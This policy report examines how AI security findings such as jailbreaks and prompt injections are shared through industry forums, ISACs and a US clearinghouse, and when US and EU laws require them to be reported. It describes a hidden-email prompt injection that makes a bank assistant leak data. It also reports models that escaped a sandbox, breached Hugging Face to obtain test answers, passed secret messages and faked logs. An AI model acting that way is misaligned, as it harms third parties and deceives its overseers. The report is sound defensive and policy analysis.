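In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole similarly urged Congress in June to strengthen existing sharing channels, including the Forum's, instead of creating entirely new ones. Meserole also asked for clear rules on when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to the government. The Forum says it does not lobby, and Meserole told Congress that the testimony would not advocate specific policy measures. But when the Forum was founded, Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Fortune (2023) that people who visit policymakers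 on behalf of companies are there to advance their shareholders' position. The Forum's recommendations may still be right, but this is a good reason to examine them carefully.

Lawmakers could address the Forum's concern without exempting its members from reporting. They could require a company to report a serious incident even if it had already shared the details with competitors, so that private sharing couldn't replace reporting. Merely receiving someone else's finding would create no duty to report, so companies could accept warnings freely.

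### Plans for expansion

In February the Forum said it intended to try sharing with other frontier AI companies, and in May it said it was also exploring exchanges with governments. It doesn't seem to have announced any new company or government participants by early December 2026. Many developers already have separate voluntary arrangements with US agencies, including CAISI, so governments may receive some of the same findings through these.

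The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that three of the Forum's members hoped to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the body would be modeled on FINRA, the industry body that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA can punish firms that break its rules, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI body with similar powers could require its members to share serious jailbreaks, which the Forum's voluntary agreement doesn't do. But without government oversight, outsiders would still have to trust the companies' claims that they were complying.

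## Information sharing centers and the US government clearinghouse

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement leaves out the banks, hospitals and power companies that use its members' models. Many of them already exchange security warnings through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), membership organizations that usually serve a single sector. An ISAC can pass on a finding like the one from the invented bank without naming the bank. The US government has also planned an ISAC for AI and opened a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities in July 2026, but neither gives testers an obvious place to send a jailbreak.

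### How a finding moves through an ISAC

The financial sector's center, FS-ISAC, has operated since 1999. Its members are banks, insurers and other financial firms, whose dues help pay for analysts and a secure messaging system.

Suppose the bank submits its email attack. An analyst checks the report, removes the bank's name and looks for similar reports from other members. The center then sends members an alert that describes the attack and what they can do about it. Another bank might search its mail for similar hidden text, find some and tell the analyst, who could update the alert without naming either bank. Members can also ask the first bank questions through the analyst.

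Other details could still identify the bank. The analyst can judge this risk better than the bank can, because the center can ask its members what they use. If only two members have assistants that read incoming mail, the alert should refer more vaguely to an assistant with access to customer records.

An alert that quotes a prompt injection can itself attack the members who receive it, because their AI assistants may read incoming mail. The center should keep exact prompts out of its messages and put them in an encrypted file that only a person can open.

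Findings can also move between sectors. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* says the centers exchange threat information through a National Council of ISACs. IT-ISAC, which serves technology companies, discusses AI threats in its technical committee and special interest groups. A hospital could hear about the bank's attack if someone at each center thought it worth forwarding.

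### Traffic Light Protocol labels

Security teams use Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels to tell recipients how widely they may share a message. The protocol has four colors, one of which has a stricter version. Each could suit a different part of the bank's finding.

| Label | Who may see the message | Possible use for the bank's finding |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people taking part in the exchange | The bank's name and the details of its system, in a call with the developer's engineers |
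| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need it | The exact hidden passage, for companies that will retest it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need it to protect themselves | The affected model and advice on limiting mail access |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | The general technique and the success rates before and after the filter |
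| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A short advisory after the embargo ends |

The difference between the two amber labels matters a lot when the recipient is an AI developer, because under TLP:AMBER the developer could send the message to any client that needed it, and a large developer may have thousands of clients. Sharing that widely would be useful for advice on mail access but dangerous for a working prompt.

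A company that retests a TLP:AMBER+STRICT prompt using a model that runs on another company's servers has sent the prompt outside its own organization. The labels weren't written with this case in mind, so the sender should say which models recipients may test the prompt on.

Outsiders see the TLP:CLEAR label most often. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) carries it, and so does a bulletin from the water sector's ISAC and the Environmental Protection Agency that appears in Gate 15's *Weekly Security Sprint EP 173* (2026). The more restrictive labels depend on trust. They can't stop anyone from forwarding a message, though an ISAC can expel a member that ignores them.

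### Members that receive and never send

Members have a financial reason to take warnings without contributing any. Suppose an ISAC has 100 members, and it costs a bank $10,000 in staff and lawyers' time to prepare a finding for release. If the finding saves each of the other 99 members $1,000, they gain $99,000 in total, but the bank gains nothing. These figures are invented, but any sharing group faces the same imbalance.

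Little public evidence exists on how much ISAC members contribute. Some of the clearest figures come from an automated exchange run by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of threat indicators shared through it fell by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022. This was partly because a major contributor stopped taking part, which suggests that an exchange can have many members and still depend on very few of them.

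An ISAC could ask members to report the results when they retest someone else's finding, since even a small bank can say whether an attack worked on its own assistant. This would be fairer than reserving the most detailed material for members that had contributed during the past year, which would encourage worthless reports and shut out small banks that can't afford red teams.

### The planned AI-ISAC

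In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security. A separate private body uses the same name. According to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, the center would give agencies and companies a formal channel for sharing threat intelligence, vulnerabilities and incident reports tied to AI systems.

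The center was still at an early stage in February 2026. Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, called the plan "a pre-decisional memo" with several options and knew of no launch date. He said officials didn't want to duplicate what private groups already did. The government doesn't seem to have opened the center by early December.

IT-ISAC argues that nobody needs a separate ISAC for AI. It says AI is one of many tools that attackers use, and that phishing and malware don't have their own ISACs. It adds that existing centers know their sectors and already have secure ways to exchange information with the government, so officials with intelligence on AI threats could share it today. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its argument is good for attacks that merely use AI, because a bank can defend itself against a phishing email without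 knowing whether a person or a model wrote it.

The argument is much weaker for flaws in AI systems themselves. The bank, a hospital and an airline may all rent the same model, but they belong to different ISACs, and the developer that could fix the model may belong to none of them. Each center would receive one or two odd reports, so nobody would see the pattern. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, said in CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* that AI-assisted phishing may turn out to be just phishing, or there may be something fundamentally different about AI threats that requires new ways of sharing.

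Another proposal would make AI developers their own critical infrastructure sector. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that asked the government to do this, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centers. The designation would give the industry access to federal services and make a dedicated ISAC a more natural step. But a center made up only of developers would overlap heavily with the Frontier Model Forum and still leave out the companies that build on the developers' models. A small AI-ISAC that took reports from the existing centers, compared them and contacted the developers would add more than a developer-only center.

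CISA's ability to lead this work is also in doubt. It has already published voluntary procedures for sharing information about AI security, which cover both the resilience of AI systems and attacks that use AI, according to DefendEdge's *CISA Releases the JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook and Fact Sheet*. But the White House left CISA out of the AI task force it set up in 2026. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that this could hamper the group's work with infrastructure operators. A US task force on AI met on November 12 and discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). That topic covers criminals' use of AI to attack a bank, but not a red team's findings about flaws in the bank's own model.

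### What the 2015 Act protects

Companies worry that a warning could later be used against them, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of that risk. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an alert from a law firm, lists its main protections for companies that share cyber threat information with the government:

- protection from lawsuits over the sharing
- exemption from public records requests
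- protection under antitrust law
- continued legal privilege for confidential material

*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, also lists protection from regulatory enforcement. It notes that the Act covers sharing between private organizations, so the Act applies to exchanges within an ISAC.

Companies get these protections only if they follow the Act's conditions. Before sending a report, for example, a company must remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat, so the bank would have to delete its customers' names and balances. The Act protects the bank from a lawsuit over sharing the warning, but not from one over the leak itself.

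The Act leaves private contracts in force too. If the bank's security firm has signed a non-disclosure agreement, it still needs the bank's permission to tell FS-ISAC about the attack. Contracts cover most paid red-team tests, which limits how much the Act can help organizations share the findings.

### A law that keeps expiring

The Act was in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire on December 11. K&L Gates reports that it lapsed on September 30, 2025, and that Congress then revived it through short extensions, with further brief lapses between them. The latest extension, part of a stopgap spending bill, moved the expiry date from the end of September to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

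Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the Act through 2035, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Matishak (2026) reports in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that a House bill introduced on December 8 would extend the Act again while funding the government through March 19. Paul is due to give up the chair next year, which could make a longer renewal easier.

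Sharing threat information doesn't become illegal when the Act lapses, and companies keep their protection for what they shared before. But new exchanges don't have that protection, so the companies' lawyers have to review each one. A company deciding whether to join a sharing program can't rely on a law that expires every few months.

In 2025, the Department of Homeland Security also ended the government's main council for private talks with infrastructure companies. Its 2026 replacement, ANCHOR-CI, has faced a dispute over liability. The department can close such a council's meetings to the public on its own authority, but only Congress can grant general protection from private lawsuits. Companies could therefore discuss a flaw there in confidence but still have to rely on the 2015 Act for protection from lawsuits.

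### Whether a jailbreak is a cyber threat indicator

The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify, among other things, a security vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. The Act defines a security control as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or the information on it, so some AI findings qualify as indicators much more clearly than others.

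| Finding | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes an assistant leak customer data | Indicator | The attack defeats controls on stored information |
| A jailbreak makes a model write working exploits | Arguable | The model's own system is unharmed, but the output threatens other systems |
| A jailbreak makes a model explain how to build a chemical weapon | Probably not an indicator | The danger is to people and not to an information system |
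| A jailbreak makes a model insult its user | Not an indicator | No information system is at risk |

The second row is the hardest. A model's refusal to write an exploit doesn't protect the developer's servers, so a prompt that gets past the refusal may not defeat a "security control" in the Act's sense. But the definition of an indicator also includes other attributes of a cybersecurity threat. It would be easy to argue that a jailbreak prompt was such an attribute if criminals were using it to attack hospitals, but harder if only a tester had used it.

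The Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat also weakens the case that the Act covers jailbreaks, because it excludes actions that solely violate a consumer's terms of service or license. Someone who tricks a chatbot into giving a forbidden answer, and does nothing else with it, may have only violated those terms.

Sharing the defense instead of the attack could solve only part of the problem, because the Act defines defensive measures by the threats and vulnerabilities they address. A filter against weapons questions would probably fall outside the Act for the same reason as the jailbreak. The July bill on sharing AI security risks would cover companies that share such a filter with each other, but Congress hasn't passed it.

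### The clearinghouse ordered in June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and CISA. The order defines the clearinghouse's work as coordinating the search for software vulnerabilities, confirming that they are real, and getting patches to the people who need them. Participation is voluntary.

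The White House (2026) announced on July 14 that the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, had begun accepting vulnerabilities. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes it as a coordination group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share vulnerabilities found by advanced AI. The government hasn't named the participating developers, but Anthropic has said it would take part, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

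Gold Eagle is meant to handle the large number of bug reports that models such as Claude Mythos Preview have produced. If three companies use AI to scan the same open-source program and each reports the same bug, Gold Eagle is supposed to merge the reports, confirm the bug and decide how urgent it is. K&L Gates explains that Gold Eagle then sends selected bugs to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure with suppliers. People with ordinary vulnerability reports should keep using the existing disclosure program, according to CISA guidance quoted by Wiley Rein.

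The portals have changed since the launch, which could confuse finders. According to a notice on the *Vulnerability Reporting Form* of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), anyone who wants CISA to act on a report must submit it through a new platform, VINCE-NT, after November 17. Finders can still report to CERT/CC through the old platform, under a pseudonym if they wish.

### Doubts about Gold Eagle

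Security experts disagreed about whether the government needed to build the clearinghouse. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that private companies were already doing the job well and that Congress had given the coordinating role to CISA. The Linux Foundation, Chainguard, and IBM with Red Hat had all launched similar programs in the preceding months. Moussouris saw value in a clearinghouse that checked reports before they reached software maintainers, but thought the Treasury lacked the necessary relationships with researchers and suppliers.

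Moussouris also warned that CERT/CC didn't have enough funded analysts. An automated first check matters because even a small shortage can cause long delays. If, hypothetically, 400 reports arrived each week and analysts could review 300, the backlog would reach 2,600 after six months, and a new report would wait almost nine weeks for its first review. The backlog would also be a store of unpatched flaws, and Moussouris called such a collection "a juicy target for adversaries".

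Legal protection is uncertain too. A senior official told The Record that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress didn't renew the 2015 Act (*Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). Even with the Act in force, K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that sending a report through a university's platform counts as sharing it with the federal government. Carnegie Mellon's institute is a plausible place to keep confidential reports because it is a federally funded research center, which must stay independent and generally can't compete with private industry. But that status doesn't settle whether the Act applies.

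Researchers who report flaws have less protection than companies. Under a Justice Department policy in place since 2022, federal prosecutors should decline computer-crime charges over good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing or affect state law, and any administration could change it. A tester who found a flaw by breaking a developer's usage policy would still want a safe harbor from the developer.

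### Whether flaws in AI models fit

Gold Eagle's official descriptions refer to vulnerabilities that AI finds, which are easy to confuse with flaws in AI. A bug in a hospital's scheduling software fits those descriptions if a model discovered it, but a jailbreak that a person found in the same model doesn't obviously fit. Some findings are both, such as an AI agent's discovery that a popular email assistant has a data leak like EchoLeak. That leak would be a software vulnerability that the assistant's supplier could repair.

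Flaws in the model are harder to fit into the clearinghouse. The order asks for the distribution of patches, but customers have nothing to install when a hosted model is jailbroken. Duplicate reports are also harder to identify. Two reports of a coding error can point to the same line, but someone would have to run two differently worded prompts against several models to find out whether they use the same weakness. The order doesn't assign the Commerce Department to the clearinghouse, although the department's AI testing center, CAISI, has the most relevant experience.

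The order deals with models in a separate section. It calls for classified tests of their hacking abilities and a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Officials might find jailbreaks during that period, but the order creates no process for telling other developers about them. The dispute over Fable 5 began ten days after Trump signed the order.

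CERT/CC could handle model flaws without a new order, since it already takes reports of them through FLARE-AI. Gold Eagle could add automated sorting, as well as contact with banks, utilities and hospitals that rarely deal with AI researchers. To do this, it would need to accept success rates, run reported attacks on several companies' models, and send out temporary protections when no patch exists.

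The government may be able to help most with that last task. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that telling people about a vulnerability and what they can do about it was "a really important role for the government." After the invented bank's test, for example, Gold Eagle could advise every US bank to limit its assistant's access to customer records.

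## Reports that the law requires

Gold Eagle, the ISACs and the Frontier Model Forum all depend on companies choosing to share, but some laws now require AI developers and software suppliers to report certain events to a government. Most of these duties begin only after someone has suffered harm or an attacker has used a flaw, so they exclude nearly everything a red team finds.

### Critical safety incidents in California

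California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

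Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and a person is hurt or dies as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or dies as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count during an evaluation designed to provoke the behavior.

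A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

Lawmakers narrowed this list shortly before they passed the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), amendments limited some of its categories to events that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The penalty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller frontier developers must report but face no fine under the act if they don't.

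The table applies the definition to some possible red-team findings.

| Finding | Reportable under SB 53? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak produces instructions for a biological weapon, and nobody uses them | No | No harm has occurred |
| A hidden instruction makes the invented bank's assistant leak balances in a test | No | Nobody is hurt, and the bank isn't a frontier developer |
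| A model hides its actions from monitors in a test of whether it would | No | The test was designed to provoke the behavior |
| A model hides its actions from monitors during an unrelated test | Possibly | It must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| Attackers use a known jailbreak to build a chemical weapon that injures 60 people | Yes | The catastrophic risk has come true |

The 24-hour rule doesn't apply to the case in the first row, even if the developer thinks an attack is likely, because it covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

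Under the act, a developer judging catastrophic risk can disregard information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if the public source isn't a foundation model. A company therefore can't dismiss weapon instructions from its own model because a competitor's model also provides them, a point that Anthropic's severity scale left open.

### Other ways a finding can reach the state

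Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries, by default every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A serious jailbreak could appear in either kind of summary, but the act doesn't require the summaries to describe individual findings.

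Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents can also tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and a frontier developer can't use a contract to stop them. An in-house red teamer could rely on this if a company ignored a dangerous jailbreak. Outside testers probably can't, because the late amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

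Members of the public can submit reports too, through the confidential portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

### What California keeps confidential

A report needs only the date of the event, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The report can leave out prompts, outputs and success rates. The public can't obtain incident reports, internal risk summaries or whistleblower reports through a public records request.

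The office and the attorney general may pass reports to the governor, the Legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The act creates no procedure for warning other developers whose models may have the same flaw. From January 1, 2027, the office must also produce an annual report for the Legislature and governor with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. If the report covers only a handful of incidents from a few companies, readers may still be able to identify the companies.

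No official count of incident reports seems to be public yet. At a hearing in August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local. A low count in the first annual report could mean that developers are careful, that they aren't complying, or that the definition of an incident excludes most of what goes wrong.

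### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in the summer of 2026 showed how much the definition excludes. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off its usual filters against cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated environment. The models found an unknown vulnerability, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible.

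A state official testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, although the models had attacked another company. Arnold and Llerena explain why this was at least arguable in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the incident could qualify only under the category for deception. It was unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI, and it was even harder to show that the incident demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

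The act's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception category, and only when the evaluation is designed to provoke the deception. OpenAI's test measured hacking, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated the exclusion when it reported that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The evidence of deception also grew after the official testified. In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the models had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could now make a better case that the incident was reportable, but would still have to prove that it increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires such proof before a report, when the purpose of reporting is to obtain that information.

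OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the act, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On November 18 the state published recommendations that include wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations aren't law. California bills usually take effect the January after they pass (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026), so a faster change would need a two-thirds vote or another special route.

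### New York from January 2027

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment, Senate Bill 8828, the following spring. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the amendment aligned the act with California's law. Arnold and Llerena found that New York, California and Illinois, which has passed a similar law, define a critical safety incident the same way, so a jailbreak that nobody has used will not count as one in any of the three states.

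The New York and California reporting rules differ mainly in their deadlines. New York allows 72 hours and California allows 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from Wiley Rein. California's period runs from discovery of the incident. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes a description of the planned changes in which New York's 72 hours would run from the developer's determination that an incident had occurred. If the final wording matches that description, a developer that takes a month to decide whether an event qualifies could report later in New York than in California.

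Reports will go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which can instead accept compliance with suitable federal reporting rules, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The reports will need the same four items as in California, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

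### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold for harm. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which by default include models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. These providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

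A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets fixed deadlines for reports that the law requires "without undue delay". Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident.

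| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Signatories must update their report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Hugging Face breach would fit the second row more easily than any of California's categories. However, the EU's duties apply to models on the EU market, and at least one of the models involved was unreleased.

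An unused jailbreak isn't a serious incident. But signatories give the AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, and they must update it if they have reason to think that explanation no longer holds. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could require an update, while a narrow one that the developer had allowed for probably wouldn't. Under Article 78, the authorities must protect confidential information, but they can share it with regulators outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. The rules don't require the AI Office to publish incident reports.

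### Exploited vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they use AI. Since September 11, 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products, including products that were already on sale. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in someone's system without permission. Manufacturers don't have to report flaws under this rule when testers find them in good faith.

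The manufacturer reports through a single platform, which delivers each report to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It does so in stages:

1. Within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, it sends an early warning, which can be very short.
2. Within 72 hours, it describes the product, the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and any steps that it has taken or that users can take.
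3. Within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available, it sends a final report with the severity, the impact, details of the fix and anything it knows about the attacker.

A prompt injection may never have a complete fix, but a filter that reduces its success rate would probably count as a protective measure and start the 14-day period. The final report should then give the remaining success rate, although the act doesn't mention success rates.

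The national team normally passes the report without delay to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is available. In exceptional circumstances, such as when the flaw is under an embargo, it may hold the report back for as long as security strictly requires, but it must tell ENISA about the decision and the reasons. In the most sensitive cases, ENISA at first receives only basic facts, such as the product and the general nature of the attack. One ground for this is that wider circulation would create an imminent and serious security risk.

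The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act's incident duty requires such a warning to a model's customers.

### Two events under all four regimes

Suppose a developer's testers find a universal jailbreak that unlocks help with a biological weapon, and the developer blocks it before anyone else uses it. Separately, suppose criminals send the email attack from the example of the invented bank to several European banks that bought the same AI assistant from a software company, and steal customers' balances. In the table, "the supplier" is that software company, and "the developer" is the company whose model the assistant uses.

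| Regime | Jailbreak found in a test | Prompt injection used against customers | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No incident report | No report, unless the attack leads to harm on the act's list | Combined information in an annual report |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | No incident report | The same, with 72 hours if a report is due | No incident report, since none is due |
| AI Act and Code of Practice | No incident report, but perhaps an updated safety report | The developer tells the AI Office within 5 or 15 days, if the breach is serious enough | Nothing automatically |
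| Cyber Resilience Act | No duty, but anyone may report voluntarily | The supplier tells a national team and ENISA within 24 hours, then 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix | Affected users get a warning; ENISA can list the flaw publicly after a fix |

The most dangerous finding, the jailbreak, therefore does not have to be reported as an incident anywhere, while a theft of account balance data must be reported within 24 hours. This makes some sense because the customers have already lost data and the jailbreak has hurt nobody. But if the jailbreak also works on three competitors' models, attackers could still use it there, and none of these laws requires anyone to tell those competitors.

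Which of the table's requirements apply also depends on who made the assistant. In the original example, the bank built it for its own use, so the Cyber Resilience Act probably wouldn't apply, because the bank hasn't sold a product. A service that runs entirely online may also be outside the act. Data-breach laws could still require the bank to notify customers and regulators.

### A government store of unfixed flaws

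Like the proposed clearinghouse for jailbreaks, a government system for reporting security flaws could attract thieves. Security experts raised this objection in a 2023 open letter, while the EU was drafting the Cyber Resilience Act. They also feared that governments would use the reported flaws for spying.

Exempting reports from public records requests doesn't protect them from theft. Current laws limit what a thief could learn mainly by requiring little detail. California's incident reports contain short descriptions of events, without working prompts. Early warnings in the EU can be almost as brief, and at least one attacker already has the method. But the 72-hour notification could help other criminals if it named a popular assistant and described the weakness. The power to delay circulation is useful for this reason, especially when the flaw is in a model that many products share.

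This protection also makes the reports less useful. Arnold and Llerena want enough information to judge how serious an incident was, including the safeguards in place and the time between the breach and its detection. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, also says California needs to ensure that reports on serious incidents contain enough information. Governments could get most of this information without keeping a copy of the attack, by having investigators examine the prompts on the developer's own systems.

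### Early reports and wrong reports

A company that must report within a day will often get facts wrong. When Hugging Face announced its breach, it didn't yet know that OpenAI's models were responsible. Accounts in July differed on whether two or three models had taken part, and the secret messages and faked logs came to light weeks later. A 24-hour report would have left out most of what made the event important.

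The usual approach is to ask for a short notice first and the details later, as the Cyber Resilience Act does. California also lets developers amend a report. Arnold and Llerena would allow longer deadlines for many events, including those like the Hugging Face breach, so that staff can focus on containing the damage. Longer deadlines seem right for an attack that has ended. If criminals are still emailing banks as part of an attack, even an incomplete warning within a day is useful, as long as recipients know it may change.

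### Whether duties discourage voluntary reports

The Frontier Model Forum, which distinguishes routine sharing from formal incident reports, worries that legal duties will make companies share less. The Hugging Face case gives some support to a related fear that lawsuits will do the same. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its role in the hack, and in November California's attorney general sued it, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Other companies' lawyers may now advise them to say less. But OpenAI might not have been able to keep its role secret for long, because Hugging Face had already announced the breach.

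The case also shows the limits of relying on voluntary disclosure. OpenAI let METR and Redwood study only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities earlier, and the two groups agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. In September, Reuters tied OpenAI to another incident, from May, that the company hadn't disclosed. Arnold and Llerena add that under a voluntary system, companies that disclose more attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent.

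Lawmakers can word a reporting duty to limit its discouraging effect. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, reporting a flaw doesn't by itself increase a company's liability, and a voluntary report creates no new obligations for the sender. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty applies only to the results of risk assessments, companies may do fewer or weaker assessments, so the law should also set minimum requirements for the assessments.

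They would also base reporting on how much a government could learn from an event, including safeguard failures that haven't yet hurt anyone. Serious jailbreaks found in tests would then qualify, but the rule would need a high severity threshold, because spending half an hour on each of the 62,000 violations from the 2025 agent competition would take about 15 people a full year. Developers could instead list their most severe jailbreaks, without the prompts, in the summaries they already send to California every three months.

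## What outside testers may publish about their clients

The law rarely requires anyone to report a red-team finding, so the contract between tester and client usually determines who hears about it. Most contracts allow only those two parties to see the finding. A few testers have published more, but sometimes removed so much evidence that readers couldn't check the main conclusion.

### What a hired tester promises

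Few AI red-team contracts are public, but security firms have long worked under similar terms. The client owns the report and everything in it about its systems, while the firm keeps its tools and general methods. The firm must return or delete the client's data when the work ends. It needs written permission to publish results or even name the client, and its duty of confidentiality normally prevents it from warning a third party with the same flaw. When OpenAI invited outside experts to join its red teaming network in 2023, it told them that projects often came with NDAs or stayed confidential indefinitely.

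Under such terms, the invented bank's testers could again hide instructions in an email when they test their next client, because the technique counts as a method. They couldn't reveal that the attack made the bank's assistant leak data in 14 of 50 attempts. It is less clear whether they could share the exact text of the hidden instructions, since they wrote it but the bank owns the report that contains it. The contract should settle this, because other companies need the exact text for retesting.

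The duty to delete also needs limits. The testers should delete the customers' balances as soon as they have confirmed the leak, but if they also had to delete their notes, they couldn't defend their conclusion in a later dispute. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine their independence. It recommends an agreement that covers access, information handling, conflicts of interest and legal protection.

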